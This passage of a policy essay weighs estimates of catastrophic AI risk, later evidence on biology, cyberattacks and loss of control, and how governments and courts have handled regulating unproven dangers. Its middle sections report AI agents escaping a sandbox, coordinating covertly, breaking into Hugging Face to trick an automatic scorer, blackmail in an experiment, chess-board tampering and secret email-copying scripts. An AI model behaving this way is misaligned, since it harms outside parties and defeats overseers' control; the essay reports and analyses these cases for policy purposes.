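The 13.5% figure is more relevant to a law like SB 1047 than the final 5%, because a critical harm under the bill could be as small as $500 million in damage. Spread evenly from 2021 to 2070, 13.5% is a yearly chance of about 0.3%. For a $1 trillion loss, the hypothetical $100 million duty in the earlier break-even table needed a yearly chance of only 0.02%. On Carlsmith's numbers, the duty's expected benefit would be about fifteen times its cost if it halved the risk. But his report gives no evidence that a state law would halve a worldwide risk, so a legislature would need separate evidence for that.

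Carlsmith calls his numbers "highly-unstable", and small changes to them do greatly change the result. Raising the probability of every step by ten percentage points (with the last one capped at 100%) gives about 13%, while lowering each by ten points gives 1.6%, an eightfold difference. Yet few people could defend choosing 65% over 75% as the probability that a technology that doesn't exist yet will be affordable. In Carlsmith's own tests, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%.

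Some critics object to the method of multiplying the probabilities of successive steps. When people estimate the later steps, they find it hard to imagine fully that the earlier ones have happened. If power-seeking systems had already done $1 trillion of damage, for example, much else would probably have gone wrong too, and the later steps might be more likely than they seem now. People also hesitate to give any step a very high probability. Someone who never goes above 90% can reach at most 53% with six steps and 35% with ten, so the result depends partly on how many steps the argument is split into. A catastrophe could also happen without all six steps, for instance if a less capable system seized power, so the product is a minimum for the risk from power-seeking AI.

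These objections suggest that multiplying makes the estimate too low. Carlsmith accepts that these problems are real, but replies that a single overall guess can hide how many things have to go wrong. He reworked the argument with only three steps, at 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. This is weak confirmation, since he chose the new figures knowing the old result. He also worried that his estimate might be too high, because very specific visions of the future usually turn out wrong and most of the people he discussed the subject with were already worried about it.

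A single figure also does not show how uncertain each step is. Alex Bates, in *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, puts the risk of a catastrophe from out-of-control AI at about 1.6%, but argues that averages mislead when the probabilities of the steps are uncertain by factors of ten or a hundred. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the true risk is 0.1% and a 10% chance that it is 20%. The average is then about 2%, although the true risk is probably 0.1%. A legislature that must choose a duty today and wants to minimise expected losses should still use the average. But the spread is a reason to fund research that could show which figure is correct.

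### Narayanan and Kapoor's objection

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue that governments should not base laws on these probabilities. An estimate has no authority by itself, so if they announced an 80% chance that aliens would land within ten years, people would ask for their evidence. They see only three ways a forecaster could convince a sceptic, and they think all three fail for human extinction caused by AI.

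A forecaster can estimate a probability inductively, from a set of similar past events called a reference class. Insurers do this with drivers, and their estimates might vary by about 20% depending on which drivers they compare. It is much less clear which past events to compare with a country leaving the euro. For extinction through AI, people have used the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents with many deaths as reference classes. Narayanan and Kapoor say none of these provides any evidence about whether people can build superintelligent AI or would lose control of it.

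Researchers can also estimate the probability of a catastrophe by deducing it from a trusted model. Astronomers have recorded thousands of small asteroid impacts and can extrapolate to large ones, and they can use physics to estimate how large an impact would have to be to cause a global catastrophe. Nobody has a comparable model of technological progress and government. Some researchers have estimated when AI will match people by comparing its computing needs with those of the brain, but their assumptions are much less certain, and the method does not address loss of control.

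That leaves subjective judgement, which Narayanan and Kapoor call "feelings dressed up as numbers". A forecaster's good record on other questions does little to support their estimates of rare dangers, because ordinary scoring hardly detects people who exaggerate them. Suppose one forecaster always gives the true probability, and another does the same but never goes below 1%. If the true probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 100%, the two forecasters differ on only about one question in a hundred, and by at most one percentage point. It would take about a hundred million forecasts to show which forecaster is better under one common scoring rule, and about a trillion under another.

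This calculation depends on the mixture of questions. If researchers asked only about very rare events, they would need far fewer questions. If 300 independent events each had a 1% chance, there would be about a 5% chance that none happened, so if none did, that would be good evidence that 1% was too high. But a forecaster who did well on floods and bank failures might still forecast AI risks poorly.

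*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) had already answered part of the objection by pointing out that the engineers who warned against launching the space shuttle Challenger had no large statistical trials either. It argued that risk managers often have to use imprecise and disputed expert judgements, because doing nothing also has risks. This is right, but the comparison is limited because the engineers understood the part they were worried about much better than anyone understands a future AI system.

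Molly Hickman, who works for the forecasting website Metaculus, replied directly to the essay in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* (2024). She argues that phrases such as "very unlikely" mean different things to different people, and that numbers make disagreements clearer. She imagines someone who puts the existential risk from AI at one in a million. This person sees a 1% chance of an AI-enabled cyberattack that shuts down the American power grid for a day, and would raise their estimate of existential risk to one in a thousand if it happened. These figures contradict each other, because a 1% chance of a one-in-a-thousand risk already contributes one in 100,000, ten times the person's starting estimate. The error supports her argument, because nobody would have noticed it if the person had only called the risk very low.

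Hickman's other example is Russia's invasion of Ukraine. Metaculus forecasters put the chance at 34% in mid-December 2021, 45% in late January and 70% on February 11, thirteen days before the invasion. On February 9, Al Jazeera published an article saying Russia would not invade. The forecasters did well on an unusual event, but they had news of troop movements and a long history of wars to draw on. The example supports forecasting events for which such evidence exists. Narayanan and Kapoor also favour forecasts of nearer and more measurable things, such as the effect of AI on jobs.

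Narayanan and Kapoor mainly question high estimates of existential risk. They argue that anyone who wants to restrict people's freedom must justify the estimates, so they leave aside the possibility that forecasters underestimate the risk. Yet they also predict that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk. As a reader commented under their essay, this is also a confident claim about a future they say nobody can forecast.

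One recommendation is to adopt policies that are "on balance helpful even if the risk is negligible". Publishing safety information may meet this standard, since it is useful for other reasons, but a policy whose only purpose is to protect against the risk would not. A fire extinguisher is a waste of money if the risk of fire is negligible, but people buy one because they aren't sure the risk is that low. Someone who takes uncertainty seriously should want policies that do reasonably well whether the risk is negligible or high.

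An estimate of the risk from AI includes some guess about what governments and companies will do to prevent it, which makes the estimate hard for either side of the regulation debate to use. A forecaster might give a low estimate because they think AI is fairly harmless or because they expect strict laws. In the second case, a legislature that rejected those laws because of the estimate would make the estimate wrong. Legislators need to know how much a particular legal duty would change the risk, and hardly any published estimates address this.

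### What forecasting panels found

Narayanan and Kapoor consider the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 the most careful exercise of its kind. The Forecasting Research Institute ran it for several months. The participants included AI experts and superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting events such as elections and wars. They explained their reasons and tried to persuade one another, and could earn money by doing so. Because nobody can wait until 2100 to score the answers, the organisers also rewarded people for predicting what others would forecast. The participants gave these chances that AI would cause human extinction by 2100:

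| Group | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 0.25% | 3% | 12% |
| Superforecasters | Close to zero | 0.38% | 1% |

The experts' median estimate was about eight times the superforecasters', and months of discussion changed few minds. In a follow-up study, the institute found that much of the disagreement came from different views of how the world works in general. This suggests that another round of debate is unlikely to produce an agreed figure, and that averaging the two groups' estimates would hide the disagreement without resolving it.

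Narayanan and Kapoor put little trust in the estimates of either AI researchers or superforecasters, but would prefer the superforecasters' because trained forecasters have often made better predictions than subject experts. They suspect both groups overestimate the risk. People who believe AI will transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. One common scoring rule also imposes an infinite penalty on anyone who assigns zero probability to an event that then happens, which encourages forecasters to err on the high side for unlikely events.

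Later events weakened the case for preferring the superforecasters. The tournament had also asked when an AI system would reach the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. AI systems did so in July 2025. The institute reviewed its short-range forecasts that year and reported that superforecasters had given this about a 2% chance of happening by then, and experts about 9%. Both groups had underestimated progress, and the superforecasters by more. This is a reason to distrust low estimates of extinction risk that depend on slow progress, but it does not show that the experts' 3% was right, because someone can expect rapid progress without expecting disaster.

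The gap between the groups matters less for an inexpensive duty than for an expensive one. If a legislature counts extinction as the loss of eight billion lives, even the superforecasters' median implies an enormous expected loss, and reducing it slightly would justify a good deal of testing. But the same calculation could justify stopping AI development altogether, which is why Narayanan and Kapoor consider the lack of an established method for producing the estimates so important. The more a duty costs, the more a legislature needs to know how the probability was estimated. If it cannot find out, it can use decision rules that do not require probabilities.

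### When the argument itself may be wrong

Toby Ord and his co-authors were concerned with the opposite kind of claim, an expert assurance that a disaster is extremely unlikely. When a report puts the chance of catastrophe at one in a billion, it gives the chance on the assumption that its own reasoning is sound. Ord and colleagues write X for the catastrophe and A for the argument being sound, and state the full probability as:

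P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

Suppose there is one chance in a thousand that the report contains a serious flaw, and one chance in a thousand of catastrophe if it does. The probability that the report is flawed and a catastrophe occurs is then one in a million. The total probability of catastrophe is about a thousand times the report's figure, and almost all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw.

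The chance that a safety report is flawed is probably higher than one in a thousand. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between one in a thousand and one in a hundred biomedical papers if all of them received as much scrutiny as the leading ones, and many flawed papers are never retracted. One of their examples is the safety report for a particle collider at Brookhaven in New York, which drew on a study that put the yearly chance of destroying the Earth below two in a billion. The study's argument had about 30 steps. If each step had one chance in 10,000 of containing an error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%. Five years after the collider started running, two other researchers noticed that the study had wrongly treated the Earth's survival so far as evidence of safety, although nobody would be alive to observe any other outcome. The corrected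 analysis still found the risk to be tiny, but the original report had not established that.

*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that a physicist gave a chance of less than 10^-40 that the Large Hadron Collider would create a disastrous black hole. Nobody can be nearly that certain that their reasoning contains no mistakes.

The same correction applies when an AI developer vouches for its own model. Suppose its safety report puts the chance that the model will enable a mass-casualty attack in the coming year at one in a million, but there is a 5% chance that the report is badly wrong, perhaps because the model recognised that it was being tested or the testers failed to bring out its full ability. Suppose also that, if the report is badly wrong, the chance of an attack is 1%. The overall chance is then about one in 2,000, or about 500 times the developer's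 figure.

An independent second assessment would help a great deal. If it too had a 5% chance of being badly wrong, and its mistakes were unrelated to the first team's, both would be wrong only 0.25% of the time, and the overall chance would fall to about one in 40,000. If the second team reused the first team's tests, it would probably make the same mistakes, and the figure would hardly improve. Ord and colleagues recommend replication for this reason, along with a separate team to argue that the danger is real. Their reasoning supports a legal duty to have outsiders assess a model using tests they choose themselves.

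The formula can also lower a confident pessimist's estimate. If someone puts the chance of catastrophe at 90%, and there is a 30% chance that their argument is unsound and a 5% risk if it is, the overall figure falls to about 65%. An estimate in the middle, such as Carlsmith's 5%, can move either way. With a 40% chance that his argument is flawed, the overall figure falls to 3.4% if the risk given a flaw is 1%, and rises to 11% if that risk is 20%.

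The method is weak because nobody knows how likely a catastrophe is if the argument has failed. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that any forecast that allows for this becomes a guess. Ord and colleagues admit that they have very little idea what the number should be, and use theirs only as illustrations. They also consider the objection that their reasoning would forbid everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil is safe. They reply that no plausible mechanism connects a pencil with the end of the world, so holding on to it is just as likely to be disastrous as dropping it. A frontier developer cannot give that reply about weapons or cyberattacks, because people have described specific ways a model could help with them. The developer has to explain why the danger would still be small if its own tests had missed something.

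## Whether warnings came, and whether governments acted on them

During the 2024 dispute over SB 1047, Ball, who opposed the bill, expected clear evidence of danger to arrive before a catastrophe and governments to act on it. The bill's supporters thought that by the time the evidence was clear, it would be too late. Events up to December 2026 allow a partial check of both predictions. The results differ for the main harms the bill covered, which were biological weapons, cyberattacks and harm from a model acting with little human oversight.

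### Biological weapons

The most careful evidence on biology comes from a randomised trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and gave them eight weeks in a laboratory in the summer of 2025. About half could use the internet but no chatbots. The others could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally screen for dangerous requests. Everyone attempted five tasks that together resemble the work of building a virus from its genetic sequence. They received safety training but no instruction in how to do the tasks.

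The main outcome was finishing the three central tasks, which four of the 77 people with models did (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). Other results slightly favored people with models, who did better on four of the five individual tasks and reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps more often. When the researchers pooled all the tasks, they estimated that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after the trial, so it is weaker evidence than the main result.

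The trial was also too small, given how few people finished in either group, and could easily have missed a real effect. The researchers had planned for about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the group with models to finish. If models had doubled the odds of finishing, raising the rate from 6.6% to about 12%, the trial would have had only a 36% chance of detecting the effect. The headline result is therefore poor evidence that models make no difference, although the pooled estimate is better evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not make an enormous difference.

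Results from written tests had seemed more alarming, since leading models outscore experts on many biology questions. In the laboratory, both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. People with models rated them less helpful in the eighth week than in the second, while people without them grew more confident that a model would have helped. Experts and superforecasters had predicted that 27% of people with models would finish, compared with 12% of those without. They overestimated how much models would help novices in the laboratory, although forecasters had underestimated AI's progress in mathematics.

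This evidence does not settle what later models can do. By December 2026 the models in the trial were more than a year old, and Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as an estimate of the worst case. Better models, specialised biology tools and more practised users could all raise the success rate. But a real attacker would also have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory and join the steps into one project, none of which the trial required of participants.

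The result is a real counterpart to Halden's invented trial. The study would not support an order under a law that required the state to prove that models greatly help novices. It also would not help developers who had to rule out a doubling of success, because its range extends past 2. Anthropic had described a similar difficulty with its own biology tests when it rewrote its policy that February. Legislatures may have to wait a long time for a trial that settles the matter.

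### Cyberattacks

The evidence on cyberattacks comes mostly from real events. In late 2025, attackers who allegedly worked for the Chinese state used Claude Code. In spring 2026, previews of Anthropic's Mythos model raised concern about how quickly attackers might exploit security flaws, according to National Law Review's *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time*. In August, OpenAI wrote that its then-unreleased Astra models might have "cyber-critical capabilities". On November 13, the FBI warned that hackers were using an open-source AI tool called ARTEX to automate intrusions, from the first survey of a target to the theft of its data. AND Magazine's *Part 2* is a weak source for the details of the alert because it is a commentary that relies on a newspaper's description.

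AI has helped defenders too. The Cato Institute's *Why We Shouldn't Rush to Blame AI for All Those Recent Outages* describes how AI tools found a serious flaw in PHP, a programming language that about 70% of websites use, in October 2026, and another in Java less than a month later. Many sites went offline to install the fixes. Because attackers can also use AI to find flaws, a test showing that a model is good at this cannot by itself establish whether the world has become more dangerous. That depends partly on who gets the model first and how fast organisations repair their software.

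People can also mistake ordinary failures for warnings. In mid-November 2026, outages disrupted Microsoft, the Federal Aviation Administration, United Airlines and JPMorgan Chase within about a week, and many people suspected AI. Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin repeated a contact's theory that a superintelligence might be responsible, although he also said he was 98% certain that the outages were not cyberattacks. IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* attributes the outages to a router installation at the aviation agency, a software bug at the bank and a shortage of network capacity at Microsoft. The Cato Institute adds that some banks had trouble because they were rushing to install fixes for flaws that AI had found. Several senators still wanted a fuller explanation of the aviation failure. On the evidence so far, the suspicion of AI was a false alarm, like the one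 over GPT-2.

### Experiments on loss of control

In 2024 the concern that a model might act destructively on its own rested mostly on theory. During 2025 researchers reported many experiments in which models deceived people, resisted shutdown or broke rules. In one of the best known, Anthropic gave a model the role of an assistant in a fictional company. The model read an email showing that an employee was having an affair, and used this to blackmail him.

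In *Lessons from a Chimp*, twelve researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, judged much of this work inadequate (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025). They compared it with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes sign language. Trainers believed that their chimpanzees were forming sentences. The psychologist Herbert Terrace, who had hoped for the same result, recorded every exchange with a chimpanzee called Nim and found that the trainers had been prompting Nim without realising it. Funding for the research then collapsed.

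They think research on scheming, meaning the covert and strategic pursuit of goals people did not intend, risks the same mistakes. It relies on anecdotes, often lacks control conditions, has no agreed criteria for scheming, and describes models in language that implies beliefs and desires. GPT-4 is widely said to have hired a worker through the website TaskRabbit and lied to him about being blind, but a researcher suggested the website and did the browsing. In another study, models instructed to do badly on a test did badly, which may show only that models follow instructions.

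Summerfield and colleagues object that the designers of the blackmail experiment built the scenario to produce blackmail. The designers acknowledge in the published supplementary material that the scenario ruled out other ways of reaching the goal and put the model under strong pressure. The experiment shows that a model can produce blackmail, but it provides little evidence of how often one would do so in ordinary use. Summerfield and colleagues compare the model to an actor who plays a gangster convincingly, since the audience learns nothing from the performance about how he behaves at home.

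This criticism is strong against claims about how common the behaviour is, or about what a model "wants". It is weaker against the claim that the behaviour is possible, and for some purposes possibility is enough. A model connected to a working email account would send a real threat whether or not it was playing a role. Summerfield and colleagues ask for better methods because they think the danger deserves to be taken seriously, and they accept some of the findings, such as that OpenAI's o3 model tried to rewrite the board in 74% of its chess games against a stronger program.

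### The breach of Hugging Face

A year after that critique appeared, models did real damage that no researcher had scripted. OpenAI was testing how well several models could hack, using 898 exercises called ExploitGym. It meant to keep each agent (a model that works through a task by itself over many steps) inside a sandbox, a computer environment closed off from the internet. But agents exchanged messages, escaped to the internet, and from July 11 to 13, 2026, broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" for itself and for the world in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

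Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) summarises the technical report that OpenAI released the same day. The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, gained full control of at least one, and downloaded four private code repositories. They also broke into OpenAI's own systems, where they could read 956 stored secrets and gained administrator access to part of its cloud.

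OpenAI let three outsiders study the agents' behaviour at its offices over six days, and they reported their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Two worked for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and the third for the research group Redwood Research. Greenblatt (2026) writes in a summary with the same title that about 1,200 agents used an unauthorised message board and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

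In July, Fortune (2026) reported that the agents had been looking for answers to the test in Hugging Face's datasets. But investigators later read the reasoning the agents had written down as they worked, and found that the most common reason for the attack was to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it. Many of these agents had worked out how to fake the answers within hours. The attack did not raise their scores, and OpenAI adds that the scorer never made the check they were trying to get past.

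Some of this looks like the behavior predicted in the paperclip thought experiment, in which an AI pursues resources because they help with almost any goal. OpenAI found that some agents, whose assigned goal was to pass a test, stopped working on their own exercises and began collecting passwords, access and information that might be useful to the group. But the agents did not behave as a single determined planner. They got in one another's way, some refused to take part because the attack was unethical or outside their task, and a few tried to stop the transfer of private data. Greenblatt reports that they rarely seemed motivated to deceive people; most of their deception was aimed at the scorer.

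Several objections to earlier experiments do not apply to the breach. Nobody wrote a story that led the agents to Hugging Face, and the investigators could count how often a behaviour occurred across about 1,300 transcripts. Inferring motives from a model's written reasoning is still open to dispute, as Summerfield and colleagues warn, but the servers were damaged whether or not the agents had motives. In the ranking of evidence used earlier, the evidence for loss of control has moved from laboratory demonstrations to a real incident.

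### The signs OpenAI missed

The company had several chances to stop the agents before they reached Hugging Face. The accounts by OpenAI and Axios give this sequence:

| Date in 2026 | What happened | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| May 12 | During training, an agent leaves a note for other agents in a shared software service | No response reported |
| Late May | An internal team sees an agent using the message board and agents reaching the internet without permission | The leaders who handle the July outage do not learn how much this matters |
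| June 27 | A monitoring tool flags suspicious activity | On-call staff decide not to stop the test |
| July 4 to 8 | Heavy use by agents knocks out the shared service | Staff rebuild it and resume testing |
| July 8 | Agents regain internet access and start a new message board | No response reported |
| July 11 to 13 | Agents break into Hugging Face | OpenAI does not yet know |
| July 19 to 21 | A security alert leads to an investigation | Staff stop test runs, connect the activity to Hugging Face and disclose it |

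About six weeks passed between the late-May observations and the breach. OpenAI says an automatic monitor that reads models' written reasoning would have raised an alert more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems. The company ran such monitors on much of its other work but not on these tests.

The case for waiting depends on someone recognising an early sign and having the authority to act on it. OpenAI had the data, the specialists and strong commercial reasons to prevent the breach, and its staff still misjudged what they saw. A legislature would have less information and receive it later. The public also depends on the company's cooperation for much of what it knows. OpenAI's agreement with the three investigators excluded the quality of its safeguards and the extent of the break-in, so on those points outsiders rely mainly on what OpenAI and Hugging Face have published.

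### Faulty tests and the size of the harm

A sceptic can fairly say that the breach came from a badly run test. OpenAI had reduced its models' safeguards to find out what the models could do. The 898 exercises included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and these made up 93% of the exercises that agents discussed on the message board. Earlier training had also sometimes rewarded similar cheating. When OpenAI later repeated the exercises with ChatGPT's instructions and software, the agents' tendency to attack infrastructure fell more than a hundredfold. The July breach is therefore a poor basis for estimating how often a model in ordinary use would attack a stranger's servers.

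The breach is still relevant to regulation. A faulty test at a frontier developer is dangerous because developers run powerful models with weak safeguards before anyone else can use them. Axios reports that Anthropic and Meta said in the following weeks that their models had also hacked real systems during testing. METR had already documented dozens of other incidents across the major AI companies, according to The Decoder. Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* describes OpenAI's disclosure in November that an agent had written, but never run, scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorized recipient.

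All of these incidents appear to fall far short of the harms legislators had in mind. SB 1047 set its threshold at mass casualties or $500 million in damage. A federal draft from June 2026 refers to more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). The accounts of the Hugging Face breach mention no deaths or injuries, and OpenAI says its customers' data and services were unaffected. The accounts also give no total cost, so it is hard to say exactly how far below those figures the damage was.

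SB 1047 would have covered this case only in part. If OpenAI's internal model had been large enough to fall under the bill, OpenAI would have had to secure it and be able to shut it down from the start of training. But the bill did not require a company to assess the danger before using a model only for training or evaluation, as OpenAI was doing. Legislators in 2024 had foreseen that internal use could be dangerous, but apparently not that testing could be. Ball had argued that they could write better rules once they knew what the danger looked like, and the breach supports that argument.

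### Ball's three beliefs against the record

Ball thought that urgency made sense only for someone who expected harm to leap suddenly, models to be uncontrolled and governments to be indifferent. There has been no such leap, and events have roughly matched the gradual build-up he expected. Between late 2025 and July 2026, there was AI-assisted espionage, then alarm about a new model's hacking skill, then a serious breach. None of these caused a catastrophe, according to published accounts.

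The build-up was fast, though, and steady progress can leave governments as little time to act as a sudden leap. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents might take over "the entire internet" and do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He did not derive this forecast from an established model of such attacks. Taken at face value, it puts the danger between March and September 2027. A federal bill introduced in January 2027 that moved as fast as SB 1047 would reach the president around September, and companies would then need time to comply.

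The evidence on control is less favourable to Ball. He relied on closed companies to watch their customers and cut off abusers, but customers were not using the agents that attacked Hugging Face. Most of those agents ran on an internal model that OpenAI never meant to release, no person directed them to attack, and OpenAI was not running its monitors on the tests. None of Ball's four routes to an uncontrolled model covers this case. In his favour, OpenAI did regain control. It stopped the tests, locked away the internal model's weights and paused some of its training. But it expects many other models, including open ones, to reach similar ability soon, and a pause by one company does not affect those.

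The federal government took a strong interest in frontier models in 2026 but passed no binding law on them.

### What the federal government did

The executive branch acted first, before the breach. After the previews of Mythos, the White House considered requiring government clearance before companies released some frontier models, and one official compared the idea to the review of new medicines. The order President Trump signed on June 2 instead set up a voluntary review for up to 30 days before wider release, and it expressly did not authorise any compulsory licence, according to Mondaq's *AI* (2026), a monthly report on policy in Washington.

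The same month, the administration also used compulsory powers, imposing export controls that forced Anthropic to withdraw its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models from the public. It asked OpenAI to restrict its GPT-5.6 models to approved partners. Lau, Frame and Lennett (2026), in *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, report that members of both parties questioned the legal basis for the controls and that a company sued. The government withdrew the controls by the end of June. Ball was right that the government could act within weeks when a capability alarmed officials, but the controls left no lasting rule for the next model.

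After the breach, members of Congress introduced or announced bills to audit developers, require a way to shut models down and ban superintelligence. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, wrote that the incidents had "removed lingering doubts" about what agents could do to computer systems, according to Solender (2026) in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*. Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI. Eleven AI bills cleared a House committee in July, but none had reached the floor by September 17, according to Saxena (2026) in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*.

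In September an Anthropic researcher resigned and warned that AI could kill everyone within a decade. Amodei called for slower development, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI supported him. On September 14 President Trump called the claim that AI would destroy the world a "hoax". WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reports that he asked when the leaders of an industry had ever sought regulation that would bankrupt them. The House left for its election recess without acting.

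Later that month Trump and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and the chipmaker Nvidia signed an accord at the White House. It calls for internal and external auditors to assess safety, and it leaves room for later regulation. The accord is voluntary, and Trump has encouraged "self-policing" within the industry, according to Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). An outside audit may still find problems a company has missed, but a company that dislikes the result can leave the accord. The history of Anthropic's own policy shows how voluntary commitments change when they become burdensome.

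The November elections gave Democrats control of both houses from January 2027. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) cites an exit poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. The question combined the two subjects, so some of those voters may have cared about electricity bills rather than rogue agents. Scott Wiener, a new member who wrote SB 1047, wants federal safety requirements with fines for breaking them.

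Democrats won the elections but did not gain enough seats to override a presidential veto on their own. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that they hold 56 of the 100 Senate seats and at least 259 seats in the House. According to the podcast host Rob Wiblin, ending debate in the Senate takes 60 votes, and overriding a veto takes 67 votes there and 290 in the House. If every Democrat voted for a bill, four Republican senators could get it to the president, but overriding his veto would take 11 Republican senators and up to 31 Republicans in the House. Wiblin thinks that incident reporting, whistleblower protection and shutdown requirements might attract that much support, but that limits on development would not yet.

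On December 4, 136 days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the breach, the Associated Press found no clear consensus in Congress on what a final law should contain. Members also disagreed about whether federal rules should replace state ones. States had already acted, and Illinois had passed a binding law. The president had tried to halt such state laws with an order in December 2025.

### Two readings of the same two years

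Someone who favoured waiting in 2024 can argue that the warnings worked. Serious incidents came before any catastrophe. OpenAI disclosed its role the day after discovering it, gave outsiders access, and accepted delays to its research. Members of both parties changed their priorities, and voters noticed. Congress often takes years to pass a major law, so four and a half months without one is not much of a failure, and the next law can address what actually went wrong. People who think binding rules would do more harm than good may even count the delay as a benefit.

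Supporters of early action can reply that Ball's argument depended on governments turning a demonstration into effective protection before the next, larger event, and not just on their becoming concerned. The closest thing to a binding federal restraint on the models themselves lasted less than a month and came before the breach. One of the METR investigators, writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the breach a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get". That is a personal guess, but nobody can guarantee that another warning will come or that it will be small enough to manage.

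The second reading is better supported on government so far. Ball treated indifference as the main way governments could fail. In 2026 the obstacles were disagreement about what the evidence meant and a constitution that lets one unpersuaded president block a majority. More evidence might have persuaded the president, but the breach that ended two senators' doubts did not change his public position. Ball was right that warnings would come first for cyberattacks and loss of control. His claim has less support in biology, where the best trial left the question open.

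Waiting may also affect the quality of the law that follows. Ball expected rules written after a demonstration to fit the danger better. Wiblin, who wants much stricter regulation, expects a worse shock to produce an angry public, less knowledgeable legislators, and demands simple enough for a slogan. He advises people to draft careful legislation now. A conditional duty passed before such a shock would go further than a draft, because its safeguards would take effect afterward without another vote.

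## What courts require before government may regulate an unproven danger

A developer can ask a court to strike down any law that emerges from this dispute. How much evidence American courts require depends on who is regulating and what is being regulated. They require almost none when a legislature regulates business, considerably more when an agency does, and sometimes proof of causation when the government restricts speech.

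### What a legislature may assume

The most permissive test comes from a dispute about television aerials. A 1984 federal law required cable systems to obtain a local franchise but exempted those that served only buildings under common ownership. Operators who ran cables between separately owned buildings saw no reason for the difference. The Federal Communications Commission told an appeals court that it knew of no good policy reason for the difference beyond the one a judge had suggested, which the court dismissed as "a naked intuition".

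The Supreme Court upheld the law anyway, holding in *Federal Communications Commission v. Beach Communications* (1993) that a legislative choice "may be based on rational speculation unsupported by evidence or empirical data". Under this test, called rational-basis review, an economic law survives if any reasonably conceivable facts could justify the distinctions it draws. The challenger has to rule out every such justification, including ones the legislature never considered.

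If Newsom had signed SB 1047, a developer would have had little chance of defeating it under this test by showing that legislators had no measurements from a covered model, because a very large model could conceivably help someone make a weapon. The Court also called the exact placement of a legislative line "virtually unreviewable" and said legislatures may address a problem step by step. This reasoning would have protected both the threshold of 10^26 operations and the exclusion of small models. The critics' demand for evidence was therefore a policy argument with little constitutional support.

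Justice John Paul Stevens agreed with the result but wrote that the test was "tantamount to no review at all". His complaint is a good reason not to treat a court victory as evidence that a law is wise. The test does not apply to laws that infringe fundamental rights, and the Court did not decide the cable operators' free-speech arguments.

### What an agency must find

An agency has only the powers that a statute gives it, so it often needs evidence where a legislature would not. The federal workplace safety agency, OSHA, learned this when it regulated benzene, a chemical in motor fuel that causes leukaemia at high exposures. In 1978 OSHA cut the limit in workplace air from 10 parts per million to 1. Its policy was to presume that no exposure to a carcinogen was safe unless someone clearly proved otherwise, and to set the lowest feasible limit. The U.S. Supreme Court's lead opinion called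 the evidence of harm at 10 parts per million "sketchy at best". OSHA estimated that the rule would require about $266 million of investment and reduce the exposure of 35,000 workers.

The Court struck down the new limit in 1980 by five votes to four, in what lawyers call the Benzene case. Four of the five justices in the majority held that OSHA first had to find that the existing limit left workers facing a significant risk. The fifth, William Rehnquist, thought Congress had unlawfully left the choice to the agency.

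Stevens and two other U.S. Supreme Court justices went on to explain what might count as a significant risk. A one-in-a-billion chance of fatal cancer from a drink of chlorinated water is clearly not significant, but a reasonable person might well think a one-in-a-thousand chance of death from regularly breathing petrol vapour is. These odds differ by a factor of a million, and the agency initially decides where to draw the line between them. It does not have to wait for deaths or calculate an exact probability, and it may make cautious assumptions if "a body of reputable scientific thought" supports them. Only three justices joined this passage, so it has less authority than the requirement to find a significant risk.

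OSHA might have met the test. An industry witness had estimated that benzene at the existing exposure levels would kill at most two workers in 30,000 every six years. That is up to 15 deaths over a 45-year working life, or one worker in 2,000, which is half the risk in the justices' example. But OSHA had argued that it did not need to show that any particular number was significant. It later made the necessary finding and reissued the same limit in 1987. *Safety Law—Occupational Safety and Health—The Benzene Case* quotes Stevens at the oral argument: "If you win this case, somebody may die as a result." The nine-year delay gives a fair idea of how long a demand for findings can leave people exposed to a real danger.

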